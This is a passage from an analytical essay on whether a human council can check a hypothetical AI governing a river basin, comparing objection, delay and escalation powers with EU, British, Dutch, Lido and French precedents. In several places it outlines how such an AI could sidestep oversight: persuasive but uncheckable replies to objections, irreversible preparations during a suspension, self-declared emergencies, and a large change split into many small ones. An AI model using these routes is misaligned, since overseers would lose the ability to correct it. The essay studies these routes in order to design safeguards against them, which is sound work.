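When *b* is 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the council can use at most three. "Low" then covers needs from 0 to about 0.13, "middling" runs to about 0.47, and "high" covers everything above that. The highest message is the vaguest because the council is tempted to exaggerate the need. No informative advice is possible above the cut-off of *b* = 0.25. When *b* is 0.3, for example, even two messages give 1.2.

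The table applies the same condition to other values of *b*. The last column compares the AI's average squared error after the best possible advice with its error with no advice.

| Difference in interests (*b*) | Most messages possible | AI's remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 19% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 37% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 73% |
| 0.3 | 1, which conveys nothing | 100% |

Even a few crude words of advice from a human council can be very useful to an AI that wants nearly the same thing, however large the capability gap between them. But when the AI's aims are furthest from the council's, which is when people most need to be heard, advice conveys the least information.

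The condition also gives only an upper limit on what advice could achieve. However small *b* is, the model has another stable outcome in which the AI ignores the council and the council, knowing this, says nothing useful. Requiring the AI to consult people cannot by itself prevent this outcome.

### What the model leaves out

Crawford and Sobel's model has one speaker, who speaks once. A council of 60 would include farmers downstream who want the dam gone and villagers who want it kept, and the AI could learn more by comparing their accounts than by listening to either group alone. The council would also advise repeatedly. In the model, the council does worse on average than it would if the AI could trust its exact figures, so if it expected to advise again next year, it would have a reason to build a reputation for accuracy.

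The AI could also check some of what it heard. If a villager claimed that a well depended on the reservoir, the AI could measure the well. It could follow a member's argument that the forecast contained an error without having to trust the member. The AI's greater capability helps here, because it might immediately recognise a good argument it had overlooked when someone pointed it out.

The model also fixes what each side wants before anyone speaks. It leaves out consent and any advice that changes the AI's view of what a good outcome is. In the model, the council chooses what to reveal, but a very capable AI might infer the villages' needs from how the members behave.

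The same limit applies when the AI explains itself to a council. If the AI's aims are far from the council's, the council learns little from reasons that nobody can check and that the AI can give without consequence. A formal objection is therefore useful only if someone can check the AI's answer or the AI faces consequences for a misleading one.

### The European Union's yellow card

Rost divides accountability into the standard three parts: people can see what an institution does, they can require it to justify itself, and someone can impose consequences. A formal objection requires the institution to justify itself but imposes no consequences. The European Union's "yellow card" is a close human example.

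The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. Outside the areas where only the EU may legislate, it is supposed to propose one only if the EU can act more effectively than its member countries could alone, a principle called *subsidiarity*. According to the European Commission's *Subsidiarity control mechanism*, a national parliament that thinks a proposal breaks this principle has eight weeks to send a *reasoned opinion*. Each of the 27 national parliaments has two votes, split between its chambers if it has two. If the opinions represent a third of the votes, or a quarter on matters of justice and security, the Commission must review the proposal. It may then keep, change or withdraw the proposal, but must give reasons.

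Eighteen of the 54 votes are enough to trigger a review in ordinary cases. On most ordinary legislation, a majority produces an "orange card", which also lets the European Parliament or the member governments reject the proposal on subsidiarity grounds. No proposal has ever received an orange card.

National parliaments have triggered three yellow cards. In May 2012, 12 parliaments with 19 votes objected to Monti II, a proposal on the right to strike, according to the Jacques Delors Centre (2016), a research institute. The Commission concluded that the proposal did not breach subsidiarity, but withdrew it anyway because it recognised that the proposal was unlikely to get enough political support to pass.

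In October 2013, parliaments objected to a plan for a European Public Prosecutor's Office. The Commission again found no breach and kept the proposal, but the plan eventually changed. The European Parliament's *Application of the Treaty provisions related to the principles of subsidiarity* (2025) records that 20 member countries went ahead with the office in 2017, without the unanimous agreement needed to cover the whole EU.

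The third card came in May 2016, when 14 chambers in 11 countries objected to proposed rules on workers whom employers send temporarily to another EU country. *A yellow card and the political damage* (Kreilinger) describes how Commissioner Marianne Thyssen decided that July to keep the proposal intact. The EU adopted the directive in 2018, and the European Parliament says this card had no effect.

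The voting rules for each proposal explain these outcomes better than the quality of the objections does. Monti II needed the unanimous support of member governments, so opposition from a dozen parliaments suggested it would fail. The prosecutor's office also needed unanimity, but the treaty let a smaller group of countries proceed without the rest. The rules on posted workers needed only a qualified majority, so a minority of countries could not stop them. The 2012 objection to Monti II seems to have worked mainly by warning the Commission that member governments would later reject the proposal.

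Objections that fall short of the threshold appear to have achieved less. The European Parliament counts 577 subsidiarity checks and reasoned opinions since 2009 and finds "little evidence" that the Commission significantly alters its proposals in response. Parliaments' influence may be hard to see if the Commission drops ideas it expects them to dislike before publishing a proposal. Parliaments also comment more freely outside the formal procedure. They sent 453 opinions in 2025, 90 of them on the EU's next long-term budget, according to The Brussels Times' *EU parliaments submit record opinions as subsidiarity debate intensifies in 2025*.

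Reaching the threshold requires many parliaments to object to the same proposal at the same time. In 2012 they sent 70 reasoned opinions, but the European Commission (2013) reported that these were spread across 23 proposals, with 12 opinions on Monti II. Some parliaments also object far more often than others. Between 2010 and 2014 Sweden's parliament sent 50 reasoned opinions, while those of Estonia, Hungary and Slovenia sent one each. The European Parliament attributes these differences to a lack of time, knowledge and transparency, and adds that parliaments that hold back make the threshold harder for the others to reach.

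The European Parliament wants to extend the deadline to 12 weeks. A conference of parliamentary committees asked for 10 weeks and a threshold of a quarter of the votes. The Commission opposes a lower threshold, which it says would require changing the EU's treaties, according to Agence Europe's *Lowering ‘yellow card’ threshold for national parliaments would require treaty change*.

This problem would be worse for a human council. If 20 of the basin council's 60 members had to agree on an objection within eight weeks, they might manage it for a dam, but they could not do it for thousands of smaller decisions, some of which might matter just as much to one village.

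### Declarations of incompatibility

British courts have a power that appears equally weak in law. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, a higher court that finds a law incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights can make a *declaration of incompatibility*. The law stays in force, and the declaration does not bind even the parties to the case. The government has no legal duty to respond, and Parliament has no duty to accept any remedy the government proposes.

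The latest official count is in the Ministry of Justice's *Responding to human rights judgments* (2025), which lists 63 declarations made between October 2000 and July 2025:

| What happened | Declarations |
|---|---|
| A higher court overturned the declaration | 13 |
| Parliament had already amended the law | 5 |
| Ministers changed the law by remedial order, a fast-track procedure | 11 |
| Other legislation addressed the problem | 16 |
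| Various measures addressed the problem | 1 |
| Still open | 17 |

Legislation followed 27 of the 63 declarations, or 43%. That figure understates the record, because many of the others needed no new law or were still open. Without those, legislation addressed 27 of the remaining 28. The exception was a 2007 ruling on the ban on prisoner voting, and the ministry did not treat that ruling as settled until about 2021.

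The ministry's list has no category for refusal, so a government that did not want to act could leave a declaration "under consideration". One from May 2021 still had that status more than four years later. Declarations also outnumber disputes, since nine of the 17 open declarations come from a single set of cases about the legacy of the conflict in Northern Ireland.

A change in the law does not always give the objectors what they wanted. In 2004 Britain's highest court declared that the indefinite detention of foreign terrorism suspects without trial was incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. In 2005 Parliament replaced the detention power with "control orders", which restricted suspects' movements and led to further court cases.

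An objection from someone who lives under two rules can reveal a problem that a person considering each rule alone might miss. In a 2024 case, Wendy Smith, a Romany woman, challenged a change in the law. Parliament had given the police stronger powers to move people off land where they were camping without permission, and had extended the period in which those people could not return from three months to 12. There were too few official transit sites, and they allowed stays of no more than three months, so people who left could run out of lawful places to stop before the 12 months had passed. The High Court accepted this argument and rejected her others. By December 2025 the government was still working on its response.

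Governments probably respond to declarations partly because a stronger power backs them. Someone who wins a declaration but gets no remedy can take the case to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, whose judgments the United Kingdom has a treaty duty to implement. The remedial order also makes compliance easier by letting ministers amend the law without waiting for a full bill.

The binding judgments have not always worked faster. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2001 that Britain had failed to properly investigate killings in Northern Ireland, and an international committee was still supervising Britain's response in July 2025.

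### The right to contest an automated decision

Both of these powers belong to institutions, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives individuals a right to object. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It permits them if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. When the decision is based on a contract or explicit consent, Article 22(3) entitles the person at least to "obtain human intervention", express their point of view and contest the decision.

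A person refused a loan by a bank's software can use this right alone. Elsewhere, the regulation normally gives the organisation a month to say what it has done about the request, or why it has done nothing. But Article 22(3) does not say how thorough the review must be, and contesting a decision does not suspend it. Organisations handle these challenges themselves, and no public list like the ministry's records the outcomes, so it is hard to know how often people win.

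In a February 2025 case about an Austrian credit assessment, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company must explain, in a way the person assessed can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied. The court held that a complicated formula is not enough. People need such an explanation to decide whether they have anything to contest.

The right to human intervention would not transfer easily to a governing AI, because it assumes that a human employee can review a case, understand it and change the result. If a human official could reverse any of the basin AI's decisions, people would have control over it, but if nobody could, an objection would go back to the AI that made the decision. Mushkani and colleagues also note that a right to contest deals mainly with individual decisions and gives people no share in setting the system's objectives. Under such a right, a villager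 could dispute the AI's estimate of her well, but not the weight it gives to villages in general.

### The argument that only binding powers work

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, argue that ethical oversight fails unless someone has the authority to block a decision. They discuss the military use of AI research, not the governing of AIs. They write that universities and companies produce impact assessments and ethics statements, but that nobody has the formal power to refuse a harmful military use.

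They give three reasons why this fails. Responsibility is spread across researchers, universities, funders and buyers, so each can blame the others. Organisations that hold back lose money and influence to competitors that do not. The third reason, which they call "laundering", is that paperwork replaces action, because people who have documented that they considered a risk feel they have dealt with it. Sahoo and colleagues propose vetoes with narrow, predefined triggers, appeals and protection against retaliation.

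The paper includes a small mathematical model of the three problems. If *n* organisations share responsibility, the fraction of it that anyone can enforce is αⁿ⁻¹/*n*, where α is the probability that each one coordinates with the others. With the paper's default values, six organisations and α = 0.95, this is about 13%. Competition reduces voluntary restraint to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model multiplies the two figures, so even complete ethics paperwork prevents only about 2% of the harm. A veto raises enforceability to 100% and restraint to whatever level the rule sets. But the model assumes that a veto works, so these results are not evidence that one would.

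Their central claim is also stated as a logical rule, that knowledge of a risk without authority to refuse leads to abuse. This is too strong as a general rule about objections. Declarations of incompatibility give courts no authority to refuse anything, yet legislation has followed 27 of them. The yellow card fits the argument better. In 2013 and 2016 the Commission reviewed its proposals, published its reasons and carried on. Laundering would look like this from outside, but the Commission may also have been right about subsidiarity.

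The other two problems, diffuse responsibility and competition, depend on circumstances. Responsibility is less diffuse when one named body must answer, as the Commission must for a yellow card and a lead government department does for a declaration. A single governing AI would be equally easy to identify. Competition matters less where no rival is ready to take over, but it could return if several AIs governed neighbouring regions and the one that listened most was also the slowest.

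One of the paper's examples weakens the case for vetoes. Sahoo and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, as an example of veto power, but they also say that it cannot impose sanctions and refers persistent violations to the UN Security Council. So the agency's strength comes from inspecting and escalating. Their example of hospital and university ethics boards is closer to a true veto, because researchers may not begin a study on people without the board's approval.

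### What made objections succeed

These cases suggest that an objection can be effective without binding anyone, provided that someone else can act on it later. Member governments could have voted down Monti II, and the Strasbourg court can rule against Britain. In the conversation Bagehot imagined, the king had no such ally and relied on the minister's conscience and fear of being wrong. A council that could only object to the basin AI would be in the king's position unless a court, another AI or the people who control the demolition equipment paid attention to its objections.

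It also mattered who decided whether the objection was correct. The Commission judged its own proposals after each of the three yellow cards and found no breach of subsidiarity in any of them. In Britain, the courts decide whether a law is incompatible with people's rights. Ministers can appeal against a declaration of incompatibility, but the courts also decide the appeal. The government then decides what to do about the law. If it ignores the declaration, it leaves in place a law that a court has publicly found to breach people's rights.

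Successful objectors also tended to ask for something specific. A court that declares one section of an Act incompatible gives Parliament a limited problem to fix. National parliaments may object only on grounds of subsidiarity, even when they object to the policy itself, so the Commission can answer the subsidiarity point without addressing their real complaint.

These comparisons rest on little evidence. There have been only three yellow cards, and the Commission might have abandoned Monti II without one. Judges may avoid declarations they expect the government to resist, which would inflate the success rate. Governments and the Commission also have to keep working with the bodies that object to them, and they answer to voters or their representatives. A governing AI might have none of these reasons to give way.

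An AI would also find objections much easier to answer. A government department that must reply to an objection has to assign staff, gather evidence and risk embarrassment, so the duty to answer discourages weak decisions even when nobody can block them. An AI could send all 60 council members a fluent and persuasive reply within seconds. The duty would then be almost no burden, and laundering would be easier for an AI than it is for people.

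A stricter rule could require testable answers. The basin AI might have to state how far the hill village's wells would fall in the first year after the demolition, and what it would do if that forecast was wrong. An independent gauge could then show whether the forecast was accurate. But unless the council could also delay the demolition, it would find out only after the dam was gone.

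## Delay

A delay power suspends a decision only for a limited time, but it can still change the outcome. It gives the council time to find errors. In the river basin, a member might spend a month measuring the hill village's wells and discover that the AI's forecast left them out. A suspension also gives members time to mobilise others, such as a court, a newspaper or the crews who would have to blow up the dam. Finally, a delay power gives its holder something to bargain with, because waiting costs money. If each day costs the basin 0.5 million, a 30-day suspension costs 15 million. An AI that aims to keep the basin's costs down would then do better to spend 8 million on piping water to the village in exchange for the council's agreement not to suspend the demolition.

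The council has to understand at least part of the plan to find errors in it. It can mobilise and bargain without understanding much, so those two effects should weaken less under a large capability gap. But members can abuse their bargaining power, for example by threatening to delay a good plan until the AI gives their own farms more water.

### The House of Lords

The House of Lords, the unelected chamber of the British Parliament, blocked the government's budget in 1909. The Parliament Act 1911 then replaced its veto over most bills with a power to delay them by up to two years. The Parliament Act 1949 cut this to one year, according to a summary by the UK Parliament. UK Parliament's *Legislation affecting the House of Lords* explains that the Lords can now delay most bills from the elected House of Commons for about a year, after which the Commons can reintroduce a bill in the next session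 and pass it without the Lords' consent.

Two kinds of bill follow different rules. The Lords can delay a "money bill", which deals with taxes or public spending, for no more than a month. They can still veto any bill to extend the life of a Parliament beyond five years, so a majority in the Commons cannot use the override to postpone its own election.

The Institute for Government, a think tank, gives the basic rationale: the Lords may ask the Commons to think again, but the elected chamber should get its way in the end. The Commons has rarely had to use its power to override the Lords. The education website tutor2u counts seven uses since 1911, most recently for the Hunting Act 2004. According to government guidance titled *Money bills*, no bill has ever become law under the one-month rule.

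Most of the Lords' influence comes earlier, when they vote to amend a bill against the government's wishes. UK Parliament's *Government defeats in the House of Lords* (2024) lists 11 such defeats in the 2014–15 session and 128 in 2021–22. The Commons can reverse them, but if the Lords keep insisting on their amendments, the government may have to either concede or wait a long time.

It is harder to establish how often the defeats last. Hansard, the official record of parliamentary proceedings, lists defeats on bills between March and November 1993. The Commons overturned eight and accepted three, one with changes. A 1999 reform removed most hereditary members from the Lords and left no party with a majority there. *The Policy Impact of Defeats in the House of Lords* examines defeats after that reform and finds that the Commons substantially accepted many of them, including many on key policies.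 The size of the majority against the government did not explain which defeats lasted.

Any exact success rate depends on how one counts compromises. In the 1997–98 session the Lords defeated the government over when officials could disclose personal data for tax and crime prevention, and the Commons accepted part of the change by substituting its own wording. Hansard records that when another member asked for totals, Lord Carter replied for the government that it was "a matter of interpretation" whether such a substitute was an acceptance or a compromise. In Holyrood's *Broken record*, Mark Shephard of the University of Strathclyde argues that neither the number of defeats nor the number overridden measures the chamber's impact. A government that expects a defeat may change its bill beforehand, which a count of votes would not show.

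The Lords also give way when they could hold out. In April 2024 they dropped their last two amendments to a bill on sending asylum seekers to Rwanda after the bill had gone back and forth between the chambers four times, according to the Electoral Reform Society's *What happens when the Lords defeat the Government?*. The Parliament Acts would have let them delay the bill much longer.

The 1949 Act shows a weakness in the design, because the Lords could delay the loss of half their power but could not prevent it. The Labour government feared that the Lords would obstruct its plans to nationalise industries. The Commons passed the bill to shorten the delay in 1947, and it became law in December 1949 under the 1911 Act's own override, as the Hansard Society describes. Opponents of the hunting ban later challenged the 1949 Act's validity in court and lost. If the basin AI could propose a shorter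 delay and then wait out the current one, it could repeat this until no delay remained. The basin's rules would therefore need to exempt changes to the delay power from the override, just as the 1911 Act exempted bills to prolong a Parliament.

### The Dutch works council

In the Netherlands, workplaces with 50 or more employees must have a *works council*, a body that represents the staff. SER's *Works Councils Act* (2024), an English text of the law published by the country's Social and Economic Council, sets out the works council's right of advice. An employer must ask for the works council's advice before major decisions such as selling, closing or moving the business, or introducing important technology. It must ask early enough for the advice to make a significant difference, and must give its reasons, the expected consequences for staff and its plans for dealing with them.

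If the employer decides against the council's advice, it has to explain why and wait one month before acting, unless the council waives the wait. Within that month the council can appeal to the Enterprise Chamber, a specialised division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal. The council must show that the employer could not reasonably have reached the decision after weighing the interests involved. The court can order the employer to withdraw the decision, not to carry it out, or to reverse specified consequences.

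Most appeals last longer than the one-month suspension. The law firm Houthoff's *Enterprise Chamber case law on the right of prior advice* (2025) reports that cases took an average of 150 days in 2024, partly because some paused for settlement talks. An appeal does not automatically extend the suspension. If the employer starts to act during the case, the council has to seek a separate suspension order, as Clifford Chance's *Employee consultation in the Netherlands in case of mergers and acquisitions* (2012) explains. The law lets the court order provisional measures at once. Without that power, many appeals would end after the employer had acted.

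*Is de OR de laatste jaren slechter af bij de OK?* (Van Slooten, 2022) compiles the court's record up to 2021. The table also includes Houthoff's figures for 2024.

| | Yearly average, 1980–2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals filed | 65 | 26 | 31 | 24 | 18 |
| Share withdrawn | 73% | 73% | 80% | 66% | 61% |
| Rulings | 13 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Appeals won | 5.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

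The Netherlands has roughly 17,000 works councils, so even 65 appeals a year is very few. Meyer and Sprengers, who compiled the long-run figures, think the threat of an appeal makes employers more careful. They also assume councils usually withdraw an appeal because they got what they wanted. That is plausible but unproven, since a council might also withdraw because its lawyer expected to lose. The Ondernemingskamer (2019), as the court is called in Dutch, counted 31 withdrawals among 44 appeals in 2018, nine of them during or after the hearing.

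Bargaining seems to explain much of this pattern. According to Houthoff, councils often file an appeal to start negotiations or to add pressure during them, and companies may settle to avoid bad publicity. Because the deadline is short, some councils also file as a precaution while talks continue. *Takeovers with or without worker voice* examines two takeover bids for the company Stork and concludes that Dutch works councils can substantially influence the outcome of such bids.

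The drop in victories has several possible causes. In 2018 the Dutch Supreme Court stressed that the Enterprise Chamber must leave employers room to set their own policy. The Enterprise Chamber's president also told Van Slooten that employers seemed to follow the procedure more carefully and that more disputes went to mediation. Van Slooten thinks the courts have settled most of the big legal questions, so both sides can predict the result. He warns that three years is too short a period to show a lasting change, though the 2024 figures continue the pattern.

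A works council that wins an appeal may get only a better justification for the same decision. In the one successful appeal of 2024, the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences had decided, against its works council's advice, to phase out research on monkeys. The court found that the academy had not openly weighed the interests involved or properly explored alternatives. It required a new, properly justified decision, but the academy remained free to reach the same conclusion.

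The right is also useless where no one has set up a body to exercise it. *No worries?* (Vlaanderen, Witteman and Meij, 2024) reports that about a third of the workplaces required to have a works council in 2023 did not have one.

### Lido's dual governance

The Lords and the works councils have a fixed maximum delay, however many people object. Lido, a financial service on the Ethereum blockchain, has a variable maximum. Its users deposit ether, Ethereum's currency, and receive a token called stETH in return. Holders of a different token, LDO, vote on how the service operates, so they may approve a change that puts the users' money at risk.

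Under *dual governance*, users who dislike a decision can lock their stETH in a shared contract. Once the deposits pass a threshold, the decision is delayed, and larger deposits make the delay longer. If they pass a second, higher threshold, the decision cannot take effect until the objectors have had the chance to withdraw their money from the service. Software enforces the delay, so the voters cannot shorten it unless they find a flaw in the code.

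A variable delay helps a human council because a handful of people cannot hold up a decision for long, and nobody has to judge whether an objection is reasonable before the delay can grow. For example, the basin could allow a 5-day suspension when 2% of residents sign an objection and a 40-day one when 20% do. Signatures would be fairer than deposits, which give wealthy objectors more influence. But they would favour large towns over the hill village, which might have too few residents to reach even the lower threshold. The basin might need a separate threshold for the people a decision would harm most.

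Unlike the villagers, who cannot take their share of the river elsewhere, Lido's objectors can also leave with their money, which makes the service smaller and hurts the people who voted for the change. Lido's design is too new to have a record comparable with that of the Lords or the works councils.

### How long a delay should last

A simple calculation, invented for illustration, shows when it is worth waiting to look for errors. Suppose that the AI's decision to remove a dam is wrong with probability *p* = 0.02, and that a wrong decision would cost *L* = 1,000 million. The expected loss is then *pL*, or 20 million. Each day of delay costs *c* = 0.5 million. If there is an error, the council finds it at a rate of λ per day, so the chance of having found it after *T* days is 1 − e^(−λT). The expected gain from a delay of *T* days is

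*pL*(1 − e^(−λT)) − *cT*.

The council should keep waiting as long as another day of searching prevents more expected loss than it costs. The two are equal when *pL*λe^(−λT) = *c*, which gives the best length of delay:

*T* = (1/λ) ln(*pL*λ/*c*).

When λ is 0.1, the council would take ten days on average to find an error, and the best delay is about 14 days. When λ is below *c*/*pL*, which is 0.025 here, the formula gives a negative number, so the best delay is zero.

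| Error-finding rate per day (λ) | Best delay | Chance of finding an existing error in that time | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 days | 95% | 16.0 million |
| 0.2 | 10 days | 88% | 12.3 million |
| 0.1 | 14 days | 75% | 8.1 million |
| 0.05 | 14 days | 50% | 3.1 million |
| 0.03 | 6 days | 17% | 0.3 million |
| 0.025 or less | None | 0% | None |

A less able council should take longer, but only up to a point. A council that finds errors quickly needs little time, and a somewhat slower one needs more, but one that finds almost nothing gains too little from each day to justify waiting. A wider capability gap therefore makes delay less useful if it makes errors harder for people to find. The gap may also make errors rarer, which has the same effect. If *p* fell to 0.005, a council with λ = 0.1 would no longer gain anything by waiting.

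A decision can still be risky when the best delay is zero. A council with λ = 0.02 still faces an expected loss of 20 million, but waiting is no longer a good way to reduce it. The council would do better to improve its search, for instance by hiring outside experts or using other AI systems, though how well weaker judges can find a stronger system's errors is a separate question. Higher stakes can make waiting worthwhile. If a wrong decision would cost 10,000 million, a council with λ = 0.025 should wait about 92 days.

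The calculation assumes that someone corrects every error the council finds. A delay power does not guarantee this, because the AI may go ahead when the time runs out. The value of a delay therefore depends heavily on who decides when it ends. If only half of the errors found were corrected, the best delay at λ = 0.1 would fall from 14 days to 7, and if only a quarter were, it would fall to zero.

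The formula also assumes that the chance of finding an error stays the same each day, although people usually find the obvious errors first. It omits false alarms, in which the council persuades someone to reverse a good decision. It also omits mobilising and bargaining, which might justify a delay even when the council has no chance of finding a technical mistake.

### Speed

An AI may revise its plans every hour, while a council of 60 people may need a week to arrange a meeting, so it can be hard to tell which plan the council has suspended. If every revision restarts the delay, an AI that keeps revising can never carry out its plan. But if revisions never restart it, the AI could replace the plan on the last day with one that nobody has examined. A workable rule might restart the delay only when a revision changes something on an agreed list, such as how much water each village receives.

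The AI could also use up the council's time by sending too much information or too little. In 2017 the works council of Uniface, a Dutch software company, complained that it had received an unclear and incomplete request, without the underlying documents and with too little time to respond, according to TELFA, a network of law firms. The basin's rules could start the council's response period only when it had received the data and a usable summary.

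Early notice would reduce the time lost to a delay. The AI would probably consider removing a dam long before it was ready to do so, and if it had to tell the council then, much of the delay could run while it was still planning. Early notice would not work for gate movements that the AI chooses minute by minute, but the next day's settings can correct most of those. The council could therefore reserve its delay power for decisions that are slow to prepare or hard to undo.

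### Preparations that settle the matter

A suspension achieves little if the AI can make the decision irreversible while it waits. Companies have tried something similar. On 26 April 2017, two days before Uniface asked its works council for advice, the parties to its sale signed an agreement to go ahead whatever the council advised. Van Slooten recounts that the Enterprise Chamber ruled against this practice, and that the Chamber's president at the time later said he could not understand how anyone could put this in writing so openly and expect it to end well.

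Another case concerned a "letter of intent" whose terms had practically completed a merger. The court ordered one of the parties, NPCF, to revoke its decision and undo all the consequences, according to the law firm CMS's *The Works Council is potentially entitled to prior consultation*. But the court may not infringe rights that third parties have acquired, so if an employer has already sold a factory to an outside buyer, the sale may stand even if the employer loses the case.

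The basin AI could do this in many ways, perhaps without intending to evade the council. It could drain the reservoir to prepare for demolition, sign contracts promising the water to farms downstream, or stop repairing the dam because it expected to remove it. After a few months the dam might be unsafe, and demolition would then be the right choice.

To prevent this, a suspension would have to cover preparations as well as the final act. The AI would have to keep the dam in good repair, keep the reservoir within its usual range and make any new contracts conditional on the outcome. People outside the AI's control could hold the explosives. The suspension would make delay more expensive, because the AI would have to keep spending money on a dam it might soon remove, and the council should include that spending in the cost of waiting.

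### Emergencies

If the AI predicts a flood within hours, suspending a release of water could kill people. Even in financial terms, the council in the calculation above gains from waiting only if a day's delay costs less than *pL*λ, which is 2 million when λ is 0.1. Any delay power therefore needs an exception for emergencies. But if the AI decides when the exception applies, it can escape any suspension by declaring the matter urgent. It might do so honestly, since an AI confident in its plan will tend to regard any delay as harmful.

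One remedy is to let someone other than the AI declare the emergency. In Britain the Speaker of the House of Commons, rather than the government, certifies that a bill is a money bill and so qualifies for the shorter delay. In the basin, a duty engineer could certify a flood, or the rules could let the AI open the gates without waiting when independent gauges show the water above a set level.

The exception should also allow no more than the emergency requires. A flood might justify opening the gates but not demolishing the dam, if opening the gates would be enough. The permission could expire after three days unless the council renewed it. The council could also require the AI to record its forecast beforehand, so that people could compare it with what happened. If the AI's alarms repeatedly proved false, the council could require stronger evidence for the next one.

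These rules work poorly for a danger that only the AI can foresee. Suppose the AI concludes from a subtle pattern in the data that the dam will collapse within a week, while every gauge looks normal and no engineer can follow its reasoning. The council could let it evacuate the valley and partly lower the reservoir, which would reduce the danger without destroying the dam. But if only immediate demolition would help, the council would have to either trust the AI or risk the collapse.

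### Many small decisions

Delay powers usually apply to big decisions. The Dutch right of advice covers a "significant" reduction in a company's activities and "major" investments, but not smaller steps. A governing AI could make a large change through thousands of small ones. If it lowered the reservoir's normal level by one centimetre a day, no single day's setting would seem worth suspending, but after a year the water would be more than three and a half metres lower and the hill village's wells might be dry. The AI need not be hiding anything, because small daily adjustments are a natural way to run a river.

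Rules can deal with this by applying to the total change. The basin could limit how far the reservoir's level may move in any 90 days, and treat a plan to exceed that limit as a single decision that the council can suspend. A partial precedent is the Dutch works council's separate right of consent, which covers staff rules such as working hours. SER's *Jaarverslag Bedrijfscommissie 2025* includes a case in which an employer had no formal policy on working from home, and staff and managers had made their own arrangements. The advice was that ending this practice, for example by making people come to the office, could count as a general decision that needs the council's consent.

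A limit on totals only works for quantities that somebody has thought to measure, so the council could also suspend and examine a random sample of small decisions. If a harmful pattern consisted of 200 decisions and each had a 1% chance of selection, the council would have about an 87% chance of examining at least one of them. It would still have to recognise that a harmless-looking change of one centimetre belonged to a pattern, and a sample of gate settings from different days might not reveal the pattern.

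## Escalation and the last word

When a delay ends, the body that made the disputed decision can still carry it out. Escalation sends the dispute to another body or procedure. A right to escalate has four parts: who may refer a dispute, on what grounds, to whom, and what happens to the decision in the meantime. In the Dutch appeal, a works council may challenge an employer's decision as unreasonable before the Enterprise Chamber, and the employer must wait one month before carrying out the decision.

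A flaw in any part can make the power useless. If only the governing AI could refer disputes in the river basin, the villagers could not contest the demolition unless the AI let them. If the only valid ground were an error in the forecast, nobody could bring a case over the hill village losing its water when the forecast had correctly predicted that loss. If the AI could act while the forum deliberated, the dam might be gone before the forum ruled.

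### France's reform of 1974

Before the president signs a law, France's Constitutional Council can rule that it breaches the constitution, so the law is not in force while the Council considers it. Until 1974, only four office-holders could refer an ordinary law to the Council: the president, the prime minister and the presidents of the two houses of parliament. Opposition members who had just voted against a law could not refer it, though they had the most reason to challenge it.

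In October 1974 parliament gave the same right to any 60 deputies or 60 senators (amendment text published by the Senate). The political scientists Knapp and Wright count nine laws referred between 1959 and 1974, about 0.6 a year, and 47 between 1974 and 1981, nearly seven a year. Parliamentarians referred 45 of those 47. Since 1981 they have made more than ten referrals a year on average, according to *Les 50 ans de saisine parlementaire du Conseil constitutionnel* (Frassa, Bas and colleagues, 2024), a Senate report on a conference. They now refer about a fifth of ordinary laws.

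A committee of the Sénat recorded that the government had proposed a threshold of a fifth of the members of either house, while the National Assembly preferred a tenth of all members of parliament. The final threshold mattered because it was low enough for an opposition party to act alone. The left-wing opposition nevertheless dismissed the change as a "réformette", a trivial reform, partly because it did not alter how the Council's members were chosen. Within a few years, the same parties were using the reform heavily.

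Wider grounds for review also contributed, as a 1971 ruling had begun the Council's practice of testing laws against the rights in the constitution's preamble. The jurist Jean Rivero thought this ruling would have remained theoretical if parliamentarians had not gained the right to refer laws. That right would probably also have mattered less without the ruling, since 60 deputies would have had much less to argue about if the Council had considered only procedure.

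These counts show that people used the power, but not whether it changed the laws. Gérard Larcher, the president of the Senate, told the conference that the threat of referral led people drafting amendments to avoid constitutional problems. The legal scholar Benjamin Lecoq-Pujade was less convinced, arguing that if the threat worked well, the opposition would not still be referring so many laws.

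Sixty members may also choose not to act. Another jurist, Guy Carcassonne, observed that parties do not refer a law when they do not want to break a political consensus. A minority with no allies in parliament could therefore be left out. Since 2010, however, people involved in a court case have been able to raise a constitutional question, if the highest courts let it through. In the basin, a rule that any ten of the 60 council members could refer a dispute would help the hill village only if ten of them cared about the village, so it might need its own right to refer disputes.

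### A dilemma about the last word

However many people can refer a dispute, somebody still has to settle it. This suggests that there may be no real middle ground between control and submission. The following argument does not come from a published source, though part of it resembles a problem that Rost describes:

1. Every dispute must end somewhere.
2. It ends with humans, with the AI or with a third party.
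3. If humans have the last word, the arrangement is control.
4. If the AI has the last word, the arrangement is submission with a procedure attached.
5. If a third party has the last word, the same question arises about the third party.

Every dispute about an action must end, because on any given day the dam is either standing or gone. But different parties can settle different disputes, just as every football match has a referee without one referee taking charge of every match. The people of the basin could have the last word on demolitions while the AI has it on turbine output.

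The list of possible endings is also incomplete, because a rule can settle a dispute without anyone deciding it. For example, the basin's rules might require the dam to stay up while the dispute continues. Someone has to write and interpret such a rule, but that person may have no power over the particular case.

A human last word amounts to control only if humans can intervene whenever they choose and direct what happens. A court has much less power if it must wait for someone to bring a case, may consider only certain grounds and can only forbid. The jurist Georges Vedel described the constitutional judge as a censor who says only that something is forbidden until someone amends the constitution. The French government's 1974 bill would have let the Constitutional Council take up laws on its own initiative when they appeared to threaten public liberties. A committee of the National Assembly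 rejected this provision by 15 votes to 13, and the government dropped it. Frédéric Rouvillois, a law professor, told the Senate conference that the extra power might have turned the Council into a political target, or made it so cautious that it used all its powers less.

The claim about the AI's last word is closer to the truth. If the AI decides everything, including whether it has answered an objection and whether a suspension has ended, the procedure does not protect people. They keep a small power if the AI judges only the merits of a plan and someone else decides whether it has followed the procedure, because the AI then cannot remove that power just by reinterpreting the rules.

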